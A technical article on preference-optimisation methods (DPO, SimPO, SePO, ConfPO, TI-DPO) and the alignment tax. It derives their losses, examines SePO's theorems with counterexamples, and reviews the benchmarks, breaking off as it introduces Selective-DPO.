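# Preference optimisation methods that limit the alignment tax: ConfPO, SePO, TI-DPO and related variants

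## Direct preference optimisation and the alignment tax

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers usually apply it after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and then to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training tends to make a model more useful in conversation. It can also make the model lose skills it had before, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension, and researchers call that loss the alignment tax. Since 2024, several groups have proposed variants of DPO that learn from only part of each answer or that limit how much training changes the model. These groups mostly report that judges prefer the resulting answers, but a preference score does not show whether the model has kept its earlier skills.

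### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

The raw material is a preference pair: one prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the standard procedure, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it, the SFT model writes two answers to a prompt and human labellers mark the better one. Turning such marks into a training signal takes an assumption about where preferences come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one answer depend on the gap between the two rewards:

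$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a 50% probability that $y_w$ is preferred, which rises to 73% if its reward is higher by one and 88% if higher by two. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO relies on this.

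Before DPO, the main way to use this model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then trained the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to produce answers with high reward. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

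The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this constraint keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety in the answers, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward ones. They do not list protecting unrelated skills as a purpose. The divergence is also averaged over the prompts in the preference dataset, so a policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still drift on problems that the dataset hardly contains, such as arithmetic.

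Rafailov and colleagues started from a known solution to this objective. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales each one by the exponentiated reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big)$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it means summing over every possible answer, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Solving for the reward instead gives

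$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, it is the same for both answers in a pair and drops out when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains contains only the policy and the reference model, and fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

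Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward, a score computed from the model's own probabilities. The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Training needs no separate reward model and no fresh samples from the policy. There is no longer a separate KL penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model.

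Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio between policy and reference model is $+2$ for the chosen answer and $-3$ for the rejected one. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Log-ratios of $-1$ and $-6$ give the same margin and the same loss, although the chosen answer is now less likely than before training.

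How the DPO loss treats individual tokens also matters for the variants. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The implicit reward in DPO is therefore a sum with one term per token. All the terms have the same coefficient, whether the token is a comma or a digit that makes the answer wrong.

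### SimPO: no reference model, and an average in place of a sum

Several of the methods that train on selected tokens build on a later loss than DPO's, introduced in *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). *SimPO* raises two objections to DPO: keeping a reference model in memory during training uses a lot of memory, and the quantity DPO optimises differs from the one that guides generation, which doesn't involve the reference model. After DPO training, the chosen answer had a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

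Their first change was to remove the reference model. That alone would leave the summed log-probability of an answer as its reward, and the sum tends to be lower for longer answers. Whenever the chosen answer was the longer one, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long text to compensate. So their second change was to divide by the number of tokens $|y|$, and to this average they added a target margin $\gamma$, by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

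$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w) - \bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big)\Big], \qquad \bar\ell_\theta(y) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here $\bar\ell_\theta(y)$ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the tokens of answer $y$.

Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a target margin $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the chosen answer averages a log-probability of $-0.8$ per token while the rejected one averages $-1.0$. The model already ranks the pair correctly, but the scaled gap of 0.4 is below the target of 0.5, and the pair still contributes to the gradient with about half of the maximum weight. As $\gamma$ increased, the quality of the answers first rose and then declined.

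SimPO has no explicit or implicit KL constraint, so its loss does not tie the policy to its starting point. Meng and colleagues argue that a small learning rate, preference data covering many domains, and the robustness of large models to forgetting limit drift in practice. In their experiments, divergence from the reference model stayed low. This is reassuring about drift in general, but it was observed with a particular training recipe, and the loss does not guarantee it.

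### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

The term "alignment tax" is older than DPO. The first use recorded in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI system that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one without that requirement. A comment on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the talk, describes the tax as "extra technical cost for safety", and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* counts developer time and extra computing power as well as lost performance. The literature on preference training uses the term only for lost performance.

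*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) measured the alignment tax, but not for preference training. It tested a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, and context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if the prompt were there. On two Python programming tests, the prompt made small models clearly worse but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters somewhat better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, both interventions slightly reduced performance at every model size. The paper reported these results under the heading "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" and cautioned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more.

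Three months later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found the tax in preference training proper. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 with RLHF, and labellers strongly preferred the result, InstructGPT, to the original. Without a correction, however, the training lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and translation from French to English. The remedy was to mix in the original task. Alongside each reinforcement learning update, they made an update that raised the likelihood of text from the pretraining corpus, which adds a third term to the objective:

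$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

This $\gamma$ weights the pretraining term and is unrelated to SimPO's target margin. The mixture reduced the performance losses on all the datasets and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's.

The tax appeared in this experiment even though the training already included a KL penalty. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty instead of mixing in pretraining text, the reward fell significantly and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. At least in that setting, keeping the model close to a reference model was a poor substitute for training it on pretraining text. Labellers rated the model trained without the pretraining mixture about as highly as the one trained with it, even though the model without it had lost more reading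 comprehension.

Ouyang and colleagues also explain why the alignment tax matters for safety. If alignment makes a model worse at tasks people need, users and developers have a reason to choose the unaligned one.

### Retention loss, over-optimisation and low preference scores

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, whose own remedy is to filter the preference data, give the tax an exact form. Take $K$ capability benchmarks that lie outside the preference data, scale each score $c_k$ to between 0 and 1, and average them. The loss is the average before preference training minus the average after:

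$$C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi), \qquad F = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

Kim and colleagues call $F$ catastrophic forgetting, though retention loss is a plainer name. A positive $F$ means that the model has lost capability on average. They measure success at the preference task separately, as the increase in the share of held-out pairs for which the policy assigns a higher log-probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one.

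A hypothetical example shows how a model's win rate can rise while its average benchmark score falls. Before preference training, the model wins 20% of comparisons against a fixed opponent and scores 60% on arithmetic, 40% on coding and 65% on general knowledge. After training, it wins 35% of comparisons and scores 52%, 41% and 65% on the same benchmarks. Its average score has fallen from 55% to 52.7%, a retention loss of 2.3 points (0.023 on the scale of the formula), and its arithmetic score has fallen by 8 points. If most of the comparison prompts are requests for advice or explanations, the win rate does not reflect these losses.

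Over-optimisation is a different failure. Past a certain point, further training on a preference signal makes answers worse by the standard the signal is meant to represent. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) traces this finding to work by Gao and colleagues in 2023 on separate reward models, and to later work by Rafailov and colleagues that showed the same effect in DPO-type methods. In the invented case, the reward margin would keep growing as training continued, while the win rate fell from 35% back to 28%. A method that prevents this fall prevents over-optimisation, but it may do nothing for the arithmetic, which had already got worse while the win rate was still rising.

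A low preference score is also distinct from the alignment tax. If a model still wins only 20% of comparisons after training and its arithmetic score is still 60%, it has failed to learn the preferences in the training pairs but has not become worse at arithmetic.

Measuring retention loss requires a score from before training. A table that compares a new method only with DPO does not provide one, and both models may have declined, one less than the other. The measured loss also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. Kim and colleagues subtract from the score of the reference model, the starting point of preference training, while Ouyang and colleagues compared their models with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, so their tax includes any loss from SFT. An average can hide a large loss in one skill behind small gains in others, so the separate scores are useful as well.

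### What the benchmarks test

Most of the evidence comes from seven tests. Three are preference benchmarks, in which a language model judges the answers. The details given below for these three follow Meng and colleagues' set-up. The other four are capability benchmarks, which score answers with a fixed key or an automatic check.

| Benchmark | Material | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 open-ended questions from five datasets | GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo; the result is a win rate, raw or length-controlled |
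| Arena-Hard | 500 technical problem-solving queries | GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4; the result is a win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions in eight categories | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer from 1 to 10, with no opponent |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | Share of correct choices |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems in words, with several steps each | Share of correct final numbers |
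| HumanEval | 164 short Python functions to write from a description | Share of functions that pass hidden tests |
| IFEval | About 500 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count | A program checks whether the answer complies |

AlpacaEval 2 reports two win rates because judges tend to favour long answers. The raw rate is unadjusted, and the length-controlled rate corrects for verbosity. The correction can be large. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus wrote the shortest answers of the models listed, and its win rate rose from 29.1% to 40.5% after length control. MT-Bench separates methods poorly. Ten versions of one Mistral model, each trained differently, all scored between 7.5 and 7.8 with GPT-4 as judge, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 17.1% to 32.1%.

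Arena-Hard comes closest of the three to a test of skill, because a judge can more easily mark down a wrong answer to a technical query than a dull answer to an open one. But the judge still compares whole answers and gives a single verdict that combines style and correctness. IFEval belongs with the capability benchmarks because a program scores it, yet following instructions is much of what preference training teaches. A gain on IFEval can therefore offset a loss on GSM8K in an average score, making it look as if the model has kept its capabilities.

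### What SePO, ConfPO and TI-DPO set out to do

ConfPO, SePO and TI-DPO are the main token-level methods, but none of the three papers is framed as a study of the alignment tax.

Selective preference optimisation (SePO) aims to make training more efficient. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to assign a reward to every token in a sample of answers. In the chosen answers from an instruction-following dataset, about 36% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the reward. They argued that training on the rest is noisy and wasteful, and that earlier ways of finding the important tokens took a lot of resources. SePO scores tokens with an oracle model, a separate model that is trained with DPO and can be small, and then trains the policy on about 30% of the tokens. In the EMNLP 2025 version, Yang and colleagues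 reported that this saves up to 60% of GPU training hours. They also present SePO as a way for weak models to guide the training of stronger ones, and as a way to reduce over-optimisation when the preference data come from a different distribution. Like SimPO's loss, SePO's averages over tokens and needs no reference model for the policy, but it has no target margin. The $\gamma$ in its formula is a scaling factor, like $\beta$ in SimPO.

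ConfPO, which Yoon and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, keeps SimPO's loss, including its target margin, but applies it only to tokens to which the policy itself gives a low probability. Selecting these tokens requires no second model. The stated aims are to produce better answers and to use the "KL budget" more efficiently, so that training improves preference as much as possible for a given distance from the reference model and causes less over-optimisation. Of the three methods, ConfPO comes closest to addressing retention, since a policy that has moved less may have lost less. But neither SimPO's loss nor ConfPO's contains a KL term, so the budget is a measure of how far the policy moves and does not limit it.

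TI-DPO builds on DPO and keeps the reference model. In *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO is sensitive to noise in the preference data and ignores differences in importance between tokens. They also argue that labelling answers only as good or bad is too coarse for preferences that vary by degree. Their method weights every token instead of dropping some, and adds a second loss that pulls the policy's own output towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. They aim to control the model's output more finely and to keep the weights stable when the data are noisy.

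## How SePO and ConfPO choose which tokens to train on

SePO and ConfPO both mask tokens in a loss much like SimPO's, so only some tokens of each answer count towards the loss. SePO's mask depends on the preference labels through the oracle model, while ConfPO applies the same rule to chosen and rejected answers.

### SePO's pipeline

SePO needs two small models besides the policy. Yang and colleagues proceed in five steps:

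1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on example answers. This gives the base model, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$.
2. They train a copy of the base model with DPO on preference pairs, with the base model as the reference. This gives the oracle model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ora}}$.
3. They run both models over every answer in the preference dataset and score each token.
4. They keep the highest-scoring $k$% of the tokens in each chosen answer and the lowest-scoring $k$% in each rejected one.
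5. They train the policy on the tokens they kept.

The score of a token $y_i$ is the change that DPO made to its log-probability in the small model:

$$s(y_i) = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ora}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. The score is $+0.69$ if DPO doubled the token's probability and $-0.69$ if DPO halved it. Multiplied by $\beta$, the score is the token's term in DPO's implicit reward. SePO keeps the highest-scoring tokens in a chosen answer and the lowest-scoring tokens in a rejected answer, on the reasoning that the low-scoring tokens did most to make the rejected answer worse.

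The policy then trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SePO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat u_w - \hat u_l\big)\big], \qquad \hat u = \frac{\gamma}{|y|\cdot k\%}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathbf{I}_k(y_i)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $\mathbf{I}_k(y_i)$ is 1 for a kept token and 0 for any other, with the ranking reversed for the rejected answer. The denominator is the number of kept tokens, so $\hat u$ is $\gamma$ times their average log-probability. The oracle's scores decide whether a token counts, but not how much. A chosen token that barely made the top 30% has the same coefficient as the top-ranked one. Neither small model appears in the loss, and once the masks exist the policy can train without them.

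In the main runs, $k$ was 30. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the base models, TinyLLaMA (1.1 billion parameters) and Pythia (1 billion), on UltraChat-200K, a set of conversations. They trained the oracles on all 61,135 pairs of the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The policies had between 1.1 and 13 billion parameters. A $k$ of 30 is somewhat below the share of about 36% from their GPT-4 analysis, and on question answering it took about half of the tokens to cover as much of the reward. Because $k$ is fixed, a rejected answer with one wrong digit contributes the same share of its tokens, 30%, as one that is bad throughout.

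The ranking covers every token, including the one that ends the answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helps limit excessive length, though they present this as a belief, not a measured effect. If a chosen answer rambles, the oracle can give its end token a low score, which excludes that token from the loss, whereas SimPO always trains on it.

Larger oracles separate tokens more sharply. On 5,000 pairs of answers, Pythia oracles with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters gave many tokens very high or very low scores, while the scores of smaller oracles roughly formed a bell curve. With a smaller oracle, keeping only the top 30% of tokens therefore means dropping many that scored nearly the same as those kept.

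### Theorem 1: does the score measure a token's credit?

Preference labels cover whole answers, so the data doesn't mark individual tokens as good or bad. Theorem 1 of the SePO paper is meant to justify deriving token scores from these labels. According to the theorem, a model fitted to them with DPO also contains an optimal estimate of each token's reward, and that reward is proportional to the score above.

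The proof adapts an argument by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a follow-up to the original DPO paper. It treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The proof assumes that the reward of an answer is the sum of rewards $r(s_t,a_t)$ for its tokens. It also uses the value $V^*(s_t)$, which is the future reward to be expected from state $s_t$ under the best policy, net of the KL penalty. From the standard equations of reinforcement learning it follows that

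$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t+1})$$

Summing over the answer makes nearly all the value terms cancel, because each $V^*(s_{t+1})$ that one token subtracts is added back by the next. Only $V^*(s_1)$ is left, the value of the bare prompt:

$$\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} + V^*(s_1)$$

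Both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_1)$ cancels when they are compared, as $Z(x)$ did in the derivation of DPO. Yang and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio can serve as the token's reward.

The argument is sound for whole answers, but SePO ranks single tokens, where the value terms do not cancel. Suppose, for example, that a three-token answer receives its whole reward of 1 at the last token, and that the values are 0.2 before the first token, 0.9 after it, 1.0 after the second and 0 at the end.

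| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward $r$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change in value | +0.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| $\beta$ times log-ratio | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

A rule that keeps one token in three would keep token 3 if it ranked tokens by reward and token 1 if it ranked them by log-ratio. The log-ratio equals the advantage in reinforcement learning, which is the amount by which a token improved the answer's prospects. Token 1 ranks first by this measure because it settled that the answer would turn out well. The advantage may well be the right quantity for selecting decisive tokens, but it differs from the reward that the assumption started with.

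That starting reward also cannot be recovered from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent if they differ only by a term $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences between answers to the same prompt. Infinitely many rewards are equivalent in this sense, and they can rank an answer's tokens in different orders. *RED* (2024), a paper on redistributing rewards over tokens, presents this as a strength, since DPO can implicitly carry out any such redistribution. SePO's theorem therefore guarantees one valid way of dividing the credit among tokens but gives no reason to prefer it to the others.

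Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) use the same log-ratio to weight tokens in *Se-DPO*. They concede the point but defend the choice on practical grounds, because for a given policy and reference model, the log-ratio gives one definite, reproducible way to divide an answer's total among its tokens. That is right, but the difficulty with limited data remains, since the DPO loss contains only the sum over each answer. If one oracle raises the log-probability of an answer's second token by 2 and another raises that of its tenth token by 2, both have the same loss on that pair, but SePO would build different masks from them. Only other training examples can determine which token's log-probability should be raised.

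Differences in credit between tokens can affect training even when they cancel over the answer. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), which concerns a reinforcement learning method, gives a two-token example. Credits of $+1$ and $-1$ add up to zero, the same total as no credit at all, but the resulting update raises the probability of one token and lowers that of the other. Similarly, a mask that leaves the total credit unchanged can still change which tokens receive a gradient.

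### What DPO's token scores look like in practice

Whether DPO's token scores identify the right tokens has to be tested empirically, and there is little evidence. Rafailov and colleagues trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model's log-ratios changed mostly at the altered words. They call this a qualitative observation that warrants larger studies.

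*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) gives a less flattering example from GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems. A DPO-trained model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the chosen and the rejected answer, but not to the amounts needed for the solution, such as "$7" and "$133". If SePO used scores like these, it would keep the chosen answer's line breaks in the loss and probably leave out the numbers. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also found plain DPO's token rewards imprecise in a pair from UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train SePO's oracles. Both papers propose a replacement for DPO's token rewards, so their examples may have been chosen to show DPO doing badly. Zhao and colleagues think that such noise reflects an early stage of training and settles later. If so, SePO is relatively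 safe, because its oracle finishes training before it scores any tokens.

The scores can also be negative. Averaged over text that the base model would generate, the log-ratio between a DPO-trained model and its base equals minus the KL divergence between them, which is negative whenever the two differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why chosen answers often become less likely during DPO, because developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those answers, making them resemble text it would generate. SePO's method section prescribes the same fine-tuning step, although the experiments used UltraChat instead. With that step, many tokens in a chosen answer will have negative scores. SePO keeps the top 30% of tokens whatever their sign, so when more than 70% of an answer's tokens score below zero, the policy learns to raise the probability of some tokens that the oracle had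 learned to make less likely.

### Theorem 2: can the oracle learn from a subset?

Training the oracle on part of the data would make SePO cheaper. Theorem 2 is supposed to show that this is safe. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the full preference dataset and $\mathcal{S}$ a random subset, and let $r_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $r_{\mathcal{S}}$ be the rewards that DPO learns from each. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\big[r_{\mathcal{S}}(x,y)\big] \le r_{\mathcal{D}}(x,y)$$

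for every prompt and answer. Averaged over possible subsets, the estimate is pessimistic, meaning that it never overstates the reward.

The proof has three steps. A random subset has, on average, the same distribution as the full data, which is true. From this, Yang and colleagues write, "we expect" that the optimal policy learned from the subset also equals, on average, the optimal policy learned from the full data:

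$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{S}}\big[\pi^*_{\mathcal{S}}(y\mid x)\big] = \pi^*_{\mathcal{D}}(y\mid x)$$

The last step is to take logarithms. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and the result follows.

The middle step does not hold in general. An average carries over from the data to the policy only if the policy is a linear function of the data, and DPO's optimal policy isn't one. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the base model almost always gives A and gives B with probability $10^{-10}$. Over 200 tokens, a difference of only about 0.12 in average log-probability is enough to produce that gap. B wins three of the four comparisons between the two answers in the full dataset. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum gives B a reward advantage of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and a probability of about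 0.000006.

If we draw two of the four comparisons at random, B wins both half of the time, and a fit that runs to convergence pushes B's probability to 1. The other half of the time, each answer wins once and the policy stays at the base model. B's average probability over the subsets is therefore about 0.5, far from 0.000006. The inequality also fails. Measured from the log-ratio, B's reward is 2.30 in the first case and 0 in the second, which averages 1.15, slightly above the 1.10 from the full data.

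Even a correct version of the theorem would have little bearing on SePO, because the method uses only how the tokens within an answer rank by score, not the size of the scores. An oracle that underestimated every reward by the same factor would produce the same masks, and one that was right on average about whole answers could still rank the tokens wrongly. The main runs also don't rely on the theorem, since their oracles were trained on the full dataset. Experiments are needed to show whether a smaller sample is enough.

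### ConfPO's rule and loss

ConfPO dispenses with the oracle. When an answer comes up in training, Yoon and colleagues take the probability that the policy currently gives to each of its tokens, compute the mean, and keep the tokens at or below it:

$$m(y_i) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}) \le \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

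The chosen and the rejected answer each have their own threshold $\tau$, which is the mean probability of the answer's tokens. If the tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.65, the mean is 0.71, and the method keeps the third and fifth tokens because they fall below it. Yoon and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold of 0.6 and the geometric mean, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and so never keeps more tokens. In this example the geometric mean is 0.62, which would keep only the third token.

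With $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the numbers of kept tokens in the two answers, the loss is SimPO's with the mask inserted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ConfPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\sum_{i} m(y_{w,i})\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i}) - \frac{\beta}{n_l}\sum_{i} m(y_{l,i})\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,y_{l,<i}) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

ConfPO's best settings usually had a lower $\beta$ and a higher target margin $\gamma$ than SimPO's. For Llama-3-Base, $\beta$ was 1.0 and $\gamma$ was 2.0. The best $\beta$ may be lower because averages over improbable tokens lie further apart than averages over whole answers, so a smaller multiplier produces the same gap.

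The rule also works with DPO's loss. There the reference model returns and the averages become sums:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ConfPO\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_i m(y_{w,i})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x,y_{w,<i})} - \beta\sum_i m(y_{l,i})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x,y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x,y_{l,<i})}\right)\right]$$

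The reference model affects the reward in this version but not the mask, which still depends only on the policy.

In an example from the ConfPO paper, the prompt asks for five numbers in descending order and for the first number of the new list. The rejected answer gets the order wrong and concludes that the first number is 1. The rule keeps that final "1" in the loss because its probability is below average. The tokenizer splits "22" into two tokens, and the first digit can be uncertain while the second is easy to guess, so the rule may keep the first and drop the second. The kept tokens are spread roughly evenly across the answers throughout training.

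At the start of training, the mask kept about 40% of the tokens for both Mistral-Base (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3-Base (8 billion). The share was below half because a language model gives most tokens of a fluent answer a high probability, and the few improbable ones pull the mean below the median. By the end, the share had risen to 45% for Mistral and 49% for Llama. The mask changes because the policy's probabilities change, and the threshold changes with them. Yoon and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data, so each pair was used only once, and the tokens in the last pairs were selected by a policy that several hundred updates had already changed.

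### Why low confidence, and how good the reason is

Yoon and colleagues start from surprisal theory, the idea in psycholinguistics that a word carries more information the less predictable it is from its context. They then consider the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change that a training step makes to the model's weights. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens, so one can measure how much each token contributes.

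ConfPO reports that token gradients follow a long-tailed distribution, in which most tokens have small gradients and a few have very large ones. The evidence is a plot of ten sampled sentences each for chosen and rejected answers, from Llama-3-Base. Selecting the tokens with the largest gradients would take far too much computation, because each token needs a separate backward pass through the model. ConfPO instead uses token probabilities, which the policy already computes. A token's log-probability and the size of its gradient have a strong negative rank correlation throughout training, in both chosen and rejected answers, and tokens below the mean probability have clearly larger gradients than those above it.

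To explain the correlation, they rewrite the size of the gradient as a fraction:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big\| = \frac{\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big\|}{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}$$

If the denominator accounts for most of the variation in gradient size, tokens with low probability tend to have large gradients. ConfPO tests whether it does using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the inputs that produced it. It uses a version that allows the inputs to depend on each other. The denominator received the larger share for both Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base.

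The correlation follows almost directly from how language models compute probabilities. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to those scores always has a size between $1-p$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. That is at most about 0.07 when $p = 0.95$ and at least 0.8 when $p = 0.2$. Any text would show this pattern, including text that was never part of a preference comparison. A large gradient means that training on the token will change the model a lot, not that the token is why people preferred one answer to the other.

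ConfPO does not use the preference labels to select tokens. If someone swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair before training, ConfPO would at first select the same tokens but push their probabilities in the opposite direction. SePO's oracle would learn the swapped preferences, so its token scores would change.

The confidence rule can select the wrong tokens. An unusual surname that appears in both answers has a low probability, so it stays in the loss for both, even though it has nothing to do with the preference. The opposite error seems worse. When the policy assigns a high probability to a false token in the rejected answer, ConfPO leaves that token out of the loss. The sorting example avoids this error because the policy gave the wrong number a low probability.

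Zhao and colleagues give a related reason for caution. They found that a token's implicit reward tended to fluctuate more over the second half of DPO training when the reference model had higher entropy at that position, meaning that it spread its probability more widely over possible next tokens. The rank correlation was 0.86. They therefore give a token more weight for a large implicit reward and less for high entropy. This is nearly the reverse of ConfPO's selection by low confidence, since many of the improbable tokens that ConfPO keeps are presumably at high-entropy positions.

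ConfPO's rule may still be a good one, because improbable tokens can be the right ones to train on for reasons that the gradient analysis doesn't capture. Yoon and colleagues also trained separately on low-confidence and high-confidence tokens and compared the win rates. The current case for the rule rests on this comparison and others like it. The gradient and Shapley analyses explain why the kept tokens have strong effects, but Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism needs a deeper theoretical account.

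### Selective-DPO: the gap between reference and policy

A related method falls between SePO and ConfPO. Dong (2025), in *Not All Preferences are What You Need for Post-Training*, proposes Selective-DPO, which compares the current policy with a reference model at every token. If the reference model gives a token of the chosen answer the probability $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the policy gives it $p_\theta$, the token's score is

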